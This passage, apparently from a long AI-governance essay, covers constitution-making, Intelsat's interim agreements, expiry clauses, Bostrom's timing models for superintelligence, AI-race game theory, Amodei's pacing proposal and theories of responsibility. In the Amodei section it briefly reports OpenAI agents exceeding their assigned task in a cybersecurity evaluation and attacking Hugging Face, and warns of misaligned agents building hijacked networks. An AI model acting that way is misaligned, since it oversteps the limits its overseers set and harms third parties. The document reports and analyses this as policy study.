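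Another commenter, Simon, suggested that well-regulated markets might be a viatopia. Toby Ord replied that, according to economic theory, markets without failures reach a state in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Such a state could have one person living splendidly while eight billion live in misery. Simon agreed that much would depend on redistribution.

Mathers's objection is weak when applied to the five goods, since people can know that poverty and nuclear war are bad starting points without knowing where society should end up. But Popper's reformers would want those goods too, and Simon asked for examples where the two approaches would recommend different actions. The approaches differ most over the extra conditions, because designers of a viatopia would need much of the knowledge that Popper said nobody had to set them.

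Viatopia is more useful for ranking reforms than for designing institutions. A government could first tackle the problems that would prevent it from correcting later mistakes. That would mean dealing with control of the army before tax rates, even if bad taxes caused more hardship this decade.

### Why constitutions are written in crises

Whichever approach reformers choose, they still have to persuade people to adopt the results. In his 1995 lecture *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster identified at least seven waves of constitution-writing since the late eighteenth century. New constitutions almost always followed a crisis, such as defeat in war or the collapse of a regime.

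A constitution should last for generations, so its writers need calm. A crisis encourages passion and lets people bargain with threats, but without one they may have no reason to compromise. Elster cites Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where constitutional reform stalled because nothing made it urgent. Poland did adopt a constitution in 1997, however, and Elster also mentions that Sweden calmly produced one in 1974 after almost two decades of work. Reform is therefore possible without a crisis, but it can take longer than the transition to advanced AI might allow.

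The Philadelphia convention met from May to September 1787. The American economy was prosperous, but many people believed that bad government was damaging it, and Elster thinks that belief was enough to start the constitution-making. The delegates debated in secret, which made it easier to change their minds and also to bargain hard. Gouverneur Morris told the small states that if persuasion didn't unite the country, the sword would. The delegates could also draw on a decade of experience with state constitutions, the sort of practice Popper thought a large plan required. The Constitution gained the nine ratifications it needed in June 1788 and is still in force. But it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and gave slave states extra seats in the House, and slavery ended only after a civil war.

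Officials did much of the slow work on the United Nations Charter before the San Francisco conference. American planners were studying a postwar organisation by 1942. In the late summer and autumn of 1944, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted proposals at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. In February 1945, the American, British and Soviet leaders agreed at Yalta on how the Security Council would vote. Fifty countries then finished the text in San Francisco in two months, from 25 April to 26 June 1945. The Charter took effect that October, and the organisation has survived, though vetoes have often stopped it from acting. Preparation also had limits. The delegates signed the Charter six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and it doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

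A year later, the United States tried to bring those weapons under international control. On 14 June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. There was plenty of urgency in 1946, but the plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop trying to catch up while the United States still had its lead.

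Chile followed much of Elster's advice but failed to replace its constitution. Mass protests in October 2019 led to a referendum a year later, in which 78 per cent of voters asked for a new constitution. They then elected a single-chamber assembly, separate from the legislature, by proportional representation, and gave it a year to write a draft. With a referendum before and after the assembly's work, the process roughly matched the "hourglass" that Elster recommends in *The optimal design of a constitution making process*, where the public deliberates widely at both stages. On 4 September 2022, voters rejected the draft by 62 per cent to 38. In December 2023 they also rejected a second draft, from a more conservative council, so Chile kept its much-amended 1980 constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship.

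Elster's lecture suggests two explanations for the draft's rejection. The assembly broadcast its debates, and he warns that full publicity encourages speakers to show off and become stubborn. The crisis had also eased by 2022, so voters could reject the draft with few immediate consequences. Popper's argument suggests another explanation. The draft had 388 articles and made many large changes together, including replacing the Senate. Voters who strongly disliked one change could stop it only by rejecting them all.

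These four cases support Elster's claim that crises start the process, but a crisis wasn't enough to produce agreement. Preparation helped in 1787 and 1945. In 1946, the two strongest parties couldn't agree on who should give up an advantage first. Governments that expect AI to cause a crisis could therefore draft and debate reforms beforehand, as the wartime planners did. Their drafts would probably still miss something as important as the atomic bomb.

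### Rules that expire or start later

Elster suggests delaying when a constitution takes effect, so that its writers think less about their immediate interests, but he admits that this is rarely possible in a crisis. Another option is to act quickly and limit how long the result lasts. Thomas Jefferson proposed such a limit in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, arguing that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He took the number from mortality tables, which indicated that half of living adults would be dead within about that time.

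Jefferson thought laws should expire, even though future generations could repeal permanent ones, because people who benefit from a law can block its repeal. If any decision requires two thirds of the votes, a permanent rule survives as long as slightly more than a third of voters support it, whereas a rule that expires needs two thirds to renew it. Madison worried that old rules might lapse before people had agreed on new ones, leaving government and property insecure.

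Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) quotes Jefferson in support of reauthorisation clauses, which would end major new laws and institutions after, say, 20 years unless legislators renewed them. The limit could also be an amount of computation, so that laws expired sooner if AI developed faster. For example, a law might last until the world had performed ten times as much computation as in the law's first year. That would take ten years if computation use stayed constant, but just over three if it grew 2.5-fold each year.

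Other agreements take effect only if a stated event occurs. Forethought suggests limits on claiming resources in space that would begin if an intelligence explosion had started, or once the space economy was 1 per cent as large as the Earth's. Governments that think such events unlikely would expect to give up little by signing. But someone has to decide when the event has happened, and people could argue for years about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The economic test is clearer, but it may leave little time. A space economy that doubled every six months would grow from 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's present economy to equal it in just over three years.

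### How Intelsat's interim agreements worked

The most detailed precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the American government committed to such a network in May 1961, when the Soviet Union was ahead in the space race. The government wanted a quick victory and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly network that served only rich countries. A 1962 law created Comsat, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to build the network with other countries.

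The United States could have built Intelsat, the global communications satellite system, alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a group for the best terms they could get. The Americans brought Japan, Canada and Australia into the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans. They left out the United Nations because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays there. The interim agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1964, only two years after the law that created Comsat.

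Comsat managed the system, and countries' votes depended on how much they were expected to use it. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes, and a cap on new members' shares kept it above half. But important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so it needed some European support. For certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had failed to agree after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans couldn't block such decisions permanently.

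The other countries accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members were to aim for a new agreement by 1 January 1970.

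Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in 1969. The conference on its new terms opened in February 1969. According to an interview with Abbott Washburn on Comsat History, Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to some 69 by then. Negotiators needed three conferences, and a compromise from Japan and Australia, to finish the text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years late. The new terms capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the country used the system, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself, and allowed some regional networks.

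Other countries accepted poor terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, leaving them stronger later. The United States cared most about early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and gave up later influence to get its way on that choice. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need cheaper ground stations, so that poor countries could use the network.

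The initial agreements had no expiry date, although Forethought calls them temporary. Under Article XV, they stayed in force until a replacement took effect, so a failed conference would have left the Americans with their majority. The other members still had some leverage, because any of them could leave on three months' notice and their own technology was improving. Madison would probably have approved of Article XV, because it ensured that the network always had rules.

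### Would a temporary rule expire once AI has shifted power?

Intelsat's renegotiation worked partly because the United States, which had to make concessions, was losing power relative to other countries. AI could instead make the United States more dominant. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that if it expects this, it may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Even if it signed such an agreement, it would have less reason to keep its promise when the time came.

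The UN Charter is a discouraging precedent. Smaller countries objected to the veto in 1945, and the Charter required the General Assembly to consider, in 1955, holding a review conference if none had met by then. The Assembly agreed in principle to hold one, but it never has. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each block any amendment, and they had little reason to reopen a bargain that favoured them.

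A law's expiry date restrains rulers only if they lose something when the law lapses. In 1689, the English Parliament let army officers punish mutiny by court martial, but only for about seven months, and later Parliaments usually renewed that power a year at a time. A king who stopped calling Parliament would have lost his legal means of disciplining soldiers. A king with an army of machines wouldn't need military law to make it obey, so the law's lapse wouldn't weaken him.

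When an arrangement expires, people also have to bargain again, and for that they need some source of power. When Louis XVI moved troops towards Versailles in July 1789, the Assembly had the crowds of Paris on its side. Elster recounts that Mirabeau, one of the Assembly's leaders, warned the king that the soldiers might "remember that by nature they are men". The Bastille fell soon afterwards, and the king sent the troops away. With automated troops, he would not have had to fear that his soldiers would side with the crowds.

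Limits on power therefore need different expiry rules from grants of power. If a ban on automated police expires after 20 years, anyone who wants to seize control can wait until then. Such a ban should stay in force until people agree on a replacement, as Intelsat's interim rules did. Emergency powers, or an AI project's licence to operate, should expire unless the people they affect renew them. Expiry works only if courts, soldiers or rival governments can enforce it. Legislators should set short terms, so that the first renewal comes due while the people affected can still refuse it.

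### Three proposals from 2025 and 2026

Forethought suggests that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. A limit on settling other star systems therefore doesn't need its own treaty. Adding one clause is a piecemeal change, but its purpose is viatopian, because it keeps options open. Hardly anyone yet has plans that the clause would block, so accepting it now would require little sacrifice. However, it would be hard to enforce against a country that no longer fears the others.

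MacAskill and Hadshar put forward a multilateral AI project modelled on Intelsat, without claiming that it would be desirable. This project is harder to classify as piecemeal or wholesale redesign. Popper would like that it would create only one institution and that its members could revise the terms. But Forethought thinks an organisation that controlled superintelligence might grow into something like a world government, so its mistakes might not stay small. The project's effects would be closer to those of redesigning the whole society. Interim rules would make it viatopian only if members really could renegotiate them.

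The broadest of the three is the "reverse alignment" programme in the magazine Noema. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) calls for preparing institutions, laws and skills for AI, as well as aligning AI with people. It was written with support from a coalition of 23 people and covers twelve areas, from privacy to education. For instance, people would carry digital credentials that prove they are real and unique without revealing who they are. AI companies would pay for training data through bodies like those that collect musicians' royalties. Government decisions made with AI would leave permanent records that legislatures could inspect, and citizens would have free legal models to help them challenge the state.

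The programme is mostly piecemeal, since it has no ideal end state and is described as a "portfolio of complementary bets". It also partly resembles Alexander's approach, because the reforms depend on one another. Citizens can't contest an automated decision, for example, unless the government has recorded how it was made.

Popper's assurance that small reforms do little damage doesn't hold when one institution serves a whole country. India's biometric identity system, one of the programme's own precedents, has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people and helped hundreds of millions of them get access to financial services. But authentication failures have also denied food rations and pensions to some of the poorest, and the system can be used for surveillance.

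Weyl and colleagues don't rank their twelve areas, but a government with limited time would have to. On the viatopian test, checks on the executive should come first, because a legislature that kept its power could still repair a bad training scheme later. AI makes investigation and surveillance cheaper, which Weyl and colleagues warn will mainly strengthen the executive at the expense of legislatures and courts.

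## How long would it be worth delaying AI, and could a delay be achieved?

Reformers need time to draft, test and correct new rules, and slowing AI would be one way to get it. But a delay would also postpone cures and other benefits, and some people would die waiting for them. The case for delay therefore depends on how much safer each extra year would make the outcome. It also depends on whether rival companies and governments could slow down together, since any that slowed down alone might lose to the others.

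### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die at once in an operation but will eventually die of the disease without one. Other writers have likened building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

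He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations to later work. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07 per cent a year with it, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

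If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends mostly on the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also compares only developing superintelligence now with never developing it. Developing it later can be better than either, so Bostrom does not advise anyone to take a 97 per cent risk.

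### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient might wait for surgeons to improve. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, then calculates the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
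|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With a 50 per cent risk today, the longest delay comes when safety improves at a middling rate. If it improves very slowly, people die while waiting and gain almost nothing. If it improves very fast, the work is soon done. Only an extreme starting risk justifies a long wait for slow progress. At 99 per cent, falling by 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is 58 years, and if the risk never falls the model recommends never launching. (A reader who rebuilt the model found a mistake in one of the paper's other entries. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.)

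Bostrom also varies his assumptions about what people value. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the basic wait is 9.4 years. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the wait rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years, and if people also value each additional year of life less than the one before, it rises to 8.4. These changes are small, but they can be much larger when safety improves slowly. With the same starting risk and progress of 1 per cent a year, the 3 per cent discount rate alone changes the result from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait.

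The old and the sick have less time to wait for AI, and the poor have less to lose, so the best launch date for these groups is earlier than for people who are healthy and comfortably off. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the delay.

Bostrom thinks safety research will progress fastest just after researchers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself instead of its predecessors. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk, initially 50 per cent, falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and then 5 per cent again. The best plan in this scenario is to wait 1.3 years after AGI arrives before launching it. If people could also choose when it arrived, they would do best to build it immediately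 and launch it 1.3 years from now, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He adds that a policy that responds to evidence is better than a fixed date. If developers can test a system, they should launch sooner when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. This works only if the people in charge are willing to hold back a launch when a system fails.

### A simplified model

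A simpler model, offered as an illustration and not one of Bostrom's, shows why middling progress justifies the longest wait. It also shows how much changes when future generations count. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *g* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m* the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance of dying from something else during the wait. The best delay is the number of years, *t*, that maximises

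exp(−*mt*) × (1 − *p* · exp(−*gt*)).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. Suppose the remaining risk has fallen to *r*. Waiting slightly longer reduces the risk at a rate of *g* × *r*, but it also sacrifices a good launch, which has a probability of 1 − *r*, at a rate of *m*. The two balance when *gr* = *m*(1 − *r*), so the best moment to launch is when

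*r* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *g*).

If today's risk is below that level, there is no reason to wait. Otherwise the best delay is ln(*p* ÷ *r*) ÷ *g*. A hazard of 2.5 per cent a year corresponds to Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life.

| Background hazard per year | Rate of safety progress | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if today's risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person's death) | 1% | 71% | none |
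| 2.5% (a person's death) | 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 2.5% (a person's death) | 100% | 2.4% | 3 years |
| 0.1% (human extinction) | 10% | 1% | 39 years |

(These are continuous rates, so 100 per cent a year means that the risk falls by about 63 per cent in a year, not to zero.)

In the last row, the hazard is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that something other than AI makes humanity extinct, which adds up to about 10 per cent over a century. Someone who cares about all future generations would use this hazard because extinction, unlike one person's death, would prevent those generations from existing. The best delay then rises from 9 years to 39, with the same technology and the same risk from AI. If the extinction hazard were ten times lower, the best delay would be 62 years. People who agree about how dangerous AI is may therefore want different delays only because they disagree about whose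 lives count.

The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that somebody knows *p* and *g*, that *g* and *m* stay constant, and that one decision-maker controls the launch. It also gives no value to the years people live before the launch, and it treats every launch that avoids catastrophe as equally good, even if the superintelligence serves a dictator forever.

One remedy is to widen *p* to include the permanent loss of self-government. The starting risk would then be higher, but safety research would reduce only part of it. The rest would fall only if legislatures used the delay to limit who could command powerful AI. If they did nothing, it might rise, because would-be rulers could use the delay to prepare.

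### The argument over whose interests count

Bostrom's paper shocked some people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström notes that Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the vast numbers of people who might live in the far future. Bostrom acknowledges that he sets them aside in this paper. Häggström replies that a writer is still responsible for which analysis he publishes first, especially if the one that includes those future people may come too late.

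Häggström also objects that the calculation measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that many ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 per cent risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he thinks most would consider the question mad. He calls it paternalism for an advocate of the model to reply that such people misunderstand their own interests.

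Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy makes the omission more noticeable, since patients normally decide about their own operations. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who should make it. He is right, but nobody becomes entitled to make the choice by calculating its consequences.

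Bostrom also told his critics that he sees the person-affecting view as only one component of a more plausible view. He thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even a little concern for future generations can make a much longer delay worthwhile. Another reader reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the worthwhile delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. This is the strongest objection to Bostrom's short delays because it keeps his assumptions about technology and adds only a modest sacrifice, of the kind many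 parents would make for their children.

Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer life. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace. In the paper, he suggests that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years' time. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his models show what follows if superintelligence is the only cure for ageing, but not whether it is.

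### Pauses that could backfire

Bostrom warns against treating his results as policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than no pause, and might never end. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, research would move into military programmes with less public oversight, which could make an AI-assisted coup more likely. If it stopped the training of new models while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended.

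A critic in the same discussion answered that many of these describe a failed pause. The critic said a proper pause would also cover chips and algorithms, and would last until there was broad agreement that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking. But a pause that covers more requires more control. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but a government would have to monitor what researchers wrote and discussed to stop them from improving algorithms. Bostrom lists a strong enforcement apparatus, and the totalitarian turn it might encourage, among the dangers of a pause. A wider ban therefore requires more surveillance, though it reduces the risk of a sudden leap in AI afterwards.

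Bostrom is least worried about a pause by a single leading company that uses some of its lead to work on safety. This needs no regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. Companies paused some of their own work during 2026, but Bostrom thinks the leader is currently only a few months ahead. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international one could also prevent work from moving abroad, but both would be harder to end. He suggests that two countries with equally advanced AI could suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres were idle.

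### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Rivals can fail to pause even when all of them would prefer to. In this invented example, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pace their work or race for the next three months. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without ending it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B paces | B races |
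|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pacing. B faces the same payoffs, so each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pacing. Promising to pace doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise.

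Within one country, a law can change the payoffs. If a company that races has to pay a fine worth more than 2, pacing becomes the better choice for both companies. No authority can fine the United States or China this way, so an agreement between them would have to depend on what each could do to the other later.

That becomes possible if they face the same choice every three months. Suppose each side paces until it learns that the other has raced, and then races in every later round. Let *d* be the chance that the contest continues for another round. Pacing throughout is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *d*). A side that cheats gets 5 in the first round but only 1 in each later round, a total of 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Pacing is at least as good if *d* is 50 per cent or more. The agreement can then hold without an outside authority, because neither side wants to lose the benefits of future cooperation.

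This assumes that each side notices cheating by the end of the round. If detection takes *k* rounds, a cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the agreement holds only if *d* to the power *k* is at least 50 per cent.

| Time to detect cheating | Chance of another round needed for the agreement to hold |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% |
| 1 year | 84% |
| 2 years | 92% |

Better verification therefore catches cheats and also lets an agreement survive in a less stable world, where each side thinks the race may soon be over.

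But the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating once a few months of secret work would be enough to win outright, because the loser would have no later chance to retaliate. An intelligence explosion might make such a quick win possible. Rivals therefore have the best chance of building a stable agreement early, while cheating still brings only a small lead.

A pause that shuts down data centres would also be easier to check than a speed limit on AI progress, because an inspector can tell whether a data centre is idle. To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would have to measure how fast AI is improving, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable for the most capable models.

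The race might not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that racing alone wins the 5 only if the resulting AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, and wins nothing if it does. If the risk of catastrophe is above 40 per cent, racing alone is worth less than the 3 from pacing together, so each side prefers to pace as long as the other does. The two sides then need only reassurance, which verification can provide, rather than threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would say that the race is already like this, since their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But a leader who thinks the risk is 5 per cent would still value racing alone at nearly 5. Evidence about the danger could therefore help secure an agreement as much as better inspections could.

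### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He didn't ask them to stop, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

Two developments had changed his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task in a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might be able to create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

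The Hugging Face attack is also a problem for Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause at the end. The agents did their damage during a test, so a developer can expose other people to a system while delaying its launch to study it. A late pause is therefore safe only if the developer can contain the system.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. They would check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both its models and the way it trains them.
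2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Embedded evaluators would help detect cheating sooner, so the first step would make the other two easier. Anthropic committed only to that step. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That much weaker restraint would protect the public from misuse of the newest models but leave a few companies with sole access to them.

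Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In the simplified model, this depends on how fast safety improves. Two years would reduce a 50 per cent risk only to 41 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent a year, but to 7 per cent at 100 per cent a year. Amodei expects rapid learning because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Bostrom expects safety research to be slower until AGI-capable systems exist. How much a delay would help depends on whether lessons from today's models will still apply to much more capable ones, which nobody can yet test directly.

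Amodei also wants to make sure that China doesn't overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown. He supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. If these measures widened the American lead, American companies could slow down for longer without Chinese cooperation, though only until China caught up. But the measures would also give China less reason to trust the agreement proposed in the third step, which would have to offer China something better than staying behind.

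### Doubts about the plan

In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepts that the industry is taking too little care and that the risks are real. But he thinks sincere worry about AI has become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He argues that people protect themselves from inner conflict by telling stories in which their motives are more consistent than they are. Someone who wants both to win the race and to save the world may honestly believe that the two goals never conflict.

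Goertzel thinks that any person, company or country that has to compete for limited resources can become grandiose and self-protective. Searching for trustworthy people to control AGI is therefore misguided, since those who seem trustworthy face the same pressures as everyone else. That is a reason to look for rules that would work even if the people who proposed them later changed their minds.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in whether AI development is slowed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit could help it keep its lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

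In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejected the idea that each new system carries a fixed risk. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed that carelessness can make the risks much worse, but objected that Amodei gave little argument for his claim that good practice can make them very small. He also criticised Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of staying at the frontier and encouraging competitors to copy its safety practices, arguing that it encourages them to copy its race towards superintelligence as well.

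The prisoner's dilemma supports Mowshowitz here. A company that sets a good example can make safety practices cheaper or more popular, and rivals may adopt those that help them recruit staff or win customers. But companies still gain by getting ahead, so practices that make a company lose its lead, such as limiting the speed of progress, are the least likely to spread.

### The White House, Beijing and calls for a ban

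Governments could impose such a limit, but the two most important ones, the United States and China, reacted badly to the idea. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

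Trump's remark describes a race in which second place is worth nothing and winning carries little danger. Better verification alone would not make a slowdown attractive to a leader who believes that and expects to win. China's response reflects a different concern, that a slowdown that keeps the leader ahead offers very little to the country behind. The two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI, but at least one of them would have to change its position before they could reach a deal on pace.

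Some campaigners think pacing asks for too little. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty with no end date that would prohibit advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. But they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

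In Bostrom's basic model, a permanent ban is best only if the risk is extremely high and never falls. A ban that governments can lift is easier to defend, because it works as a delay whose length depends on the evidence. It would also be easier to police than a speed limit in one respect, because any large training run would break the rules. But a ban on research into algorithms would need the intrusive controls that Bostrom fears, and every country that signed would have to trust that no secret project could succeed in the meantime.

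Governments that have refused a modest slowdown are unlikely to accept a ban unless they come to see AI as more dangerous. A serious accident might persuade them, but waiting for one is risky because it might be an accident nobody can recover from.

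## What makes someone responsible for steering?

When governments decline to slow AI, other people may conclude that they have to act instead. Even if they do have a duty to act, they could be wrong about what it allows them to do. For example, a surgeon who finds a tumour has a duty to tell the patient and offer treatment, but no right to operate without consent.

The surgeon's duty is a forward-looking responsibility, which means a duty to bring about a future result rather than blame for a past one. Firefighters have the same kind of responsibility for fires they didn't start. This duty is different from legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others. People who confuse the two wrongly conclude either that whoever understands AI best should decide for everyone, or that a company without a public mandate has no duties beyond obeying the law.

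### Grounds for a duty

In *Distributing Responsibilities*, the political philosopher David Miller (2001) asks who has to put a bad situation right when many people could. He calls this obligation remedial responsibility, and argues that it falls on some people more than others. He thinks it would be intolerable to leave people suffering because nobody had been assigned to help them.

The most familiar reason to hold someone responsible for fixing a problem is that they caused it. If a company releases a model that criminals use to break into hospital computers, it should help repair the damage. But the company may go bankrupt, or may not know how to repair it. Another reason is being able to solve the problem. A passer-by who can swim should rescue a drowning child, even if someone else pushed the child in. If ability were the only reason, though, capable people would unfairly have to keep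 fixing problems that careless people caused.

People can also have a duty because they benefit. Shareholders who grow rich from automation may have had no part in designing it, but they have more reason than most to help the workers it displaced. Others have a duty because of their role, as a safety inspector does. Roles make duties clear in advance, but only for problems that someone foresaw, and no minister's job description covers an intelligence explosion.

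Miller's connection theory treats links like these as different sources of the same obligation. His list came to include causing the harm, being to blame for it, benefiting from it, being able to help, and belonging to the same community as the people who suffer. No link always takes priority, so people have to weigh them case by case. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that under this theory a state could cause suffering abroad without having to remedy it. He adds that no international mechanism makes states do their share.

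The first objection is much weaker if the people who act first don't have to be the ones who pay. A neighbour can put out a fire and the arsonist can pay for the repairs. Likewise, a government could contain an AI accident at once and bill the developer. Brooks's point about enforcement is harder to answer, especially when the developer and the victims live in different countries.

### Responsibility without blame

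Some harms are hard to trace to anyone in particular. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) gives the example of sweatshop clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In the Philippines, it bought through an importer, an exporter and a local contractor, whose subcontractors ran factories and sent work to people's homes. A factory owner in such a chain can say that competition leaves no choice about wages, and a shopper can blame the owner.

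Courts usually look for someone whose voluntary act caused the harm. Young calls this the liability model and would keep it for cases such as managers who hire thugs to beat workers. But she argues that everyone who takes part in the clothing trade helps sustain it by following its normal rules, and therefore shares a responsibility to change them. No shopper can do that alone, so people can meet this responsibility only by organising with others. The workers share it too, because they have the strongest interest in change and know things that outsiders don't.

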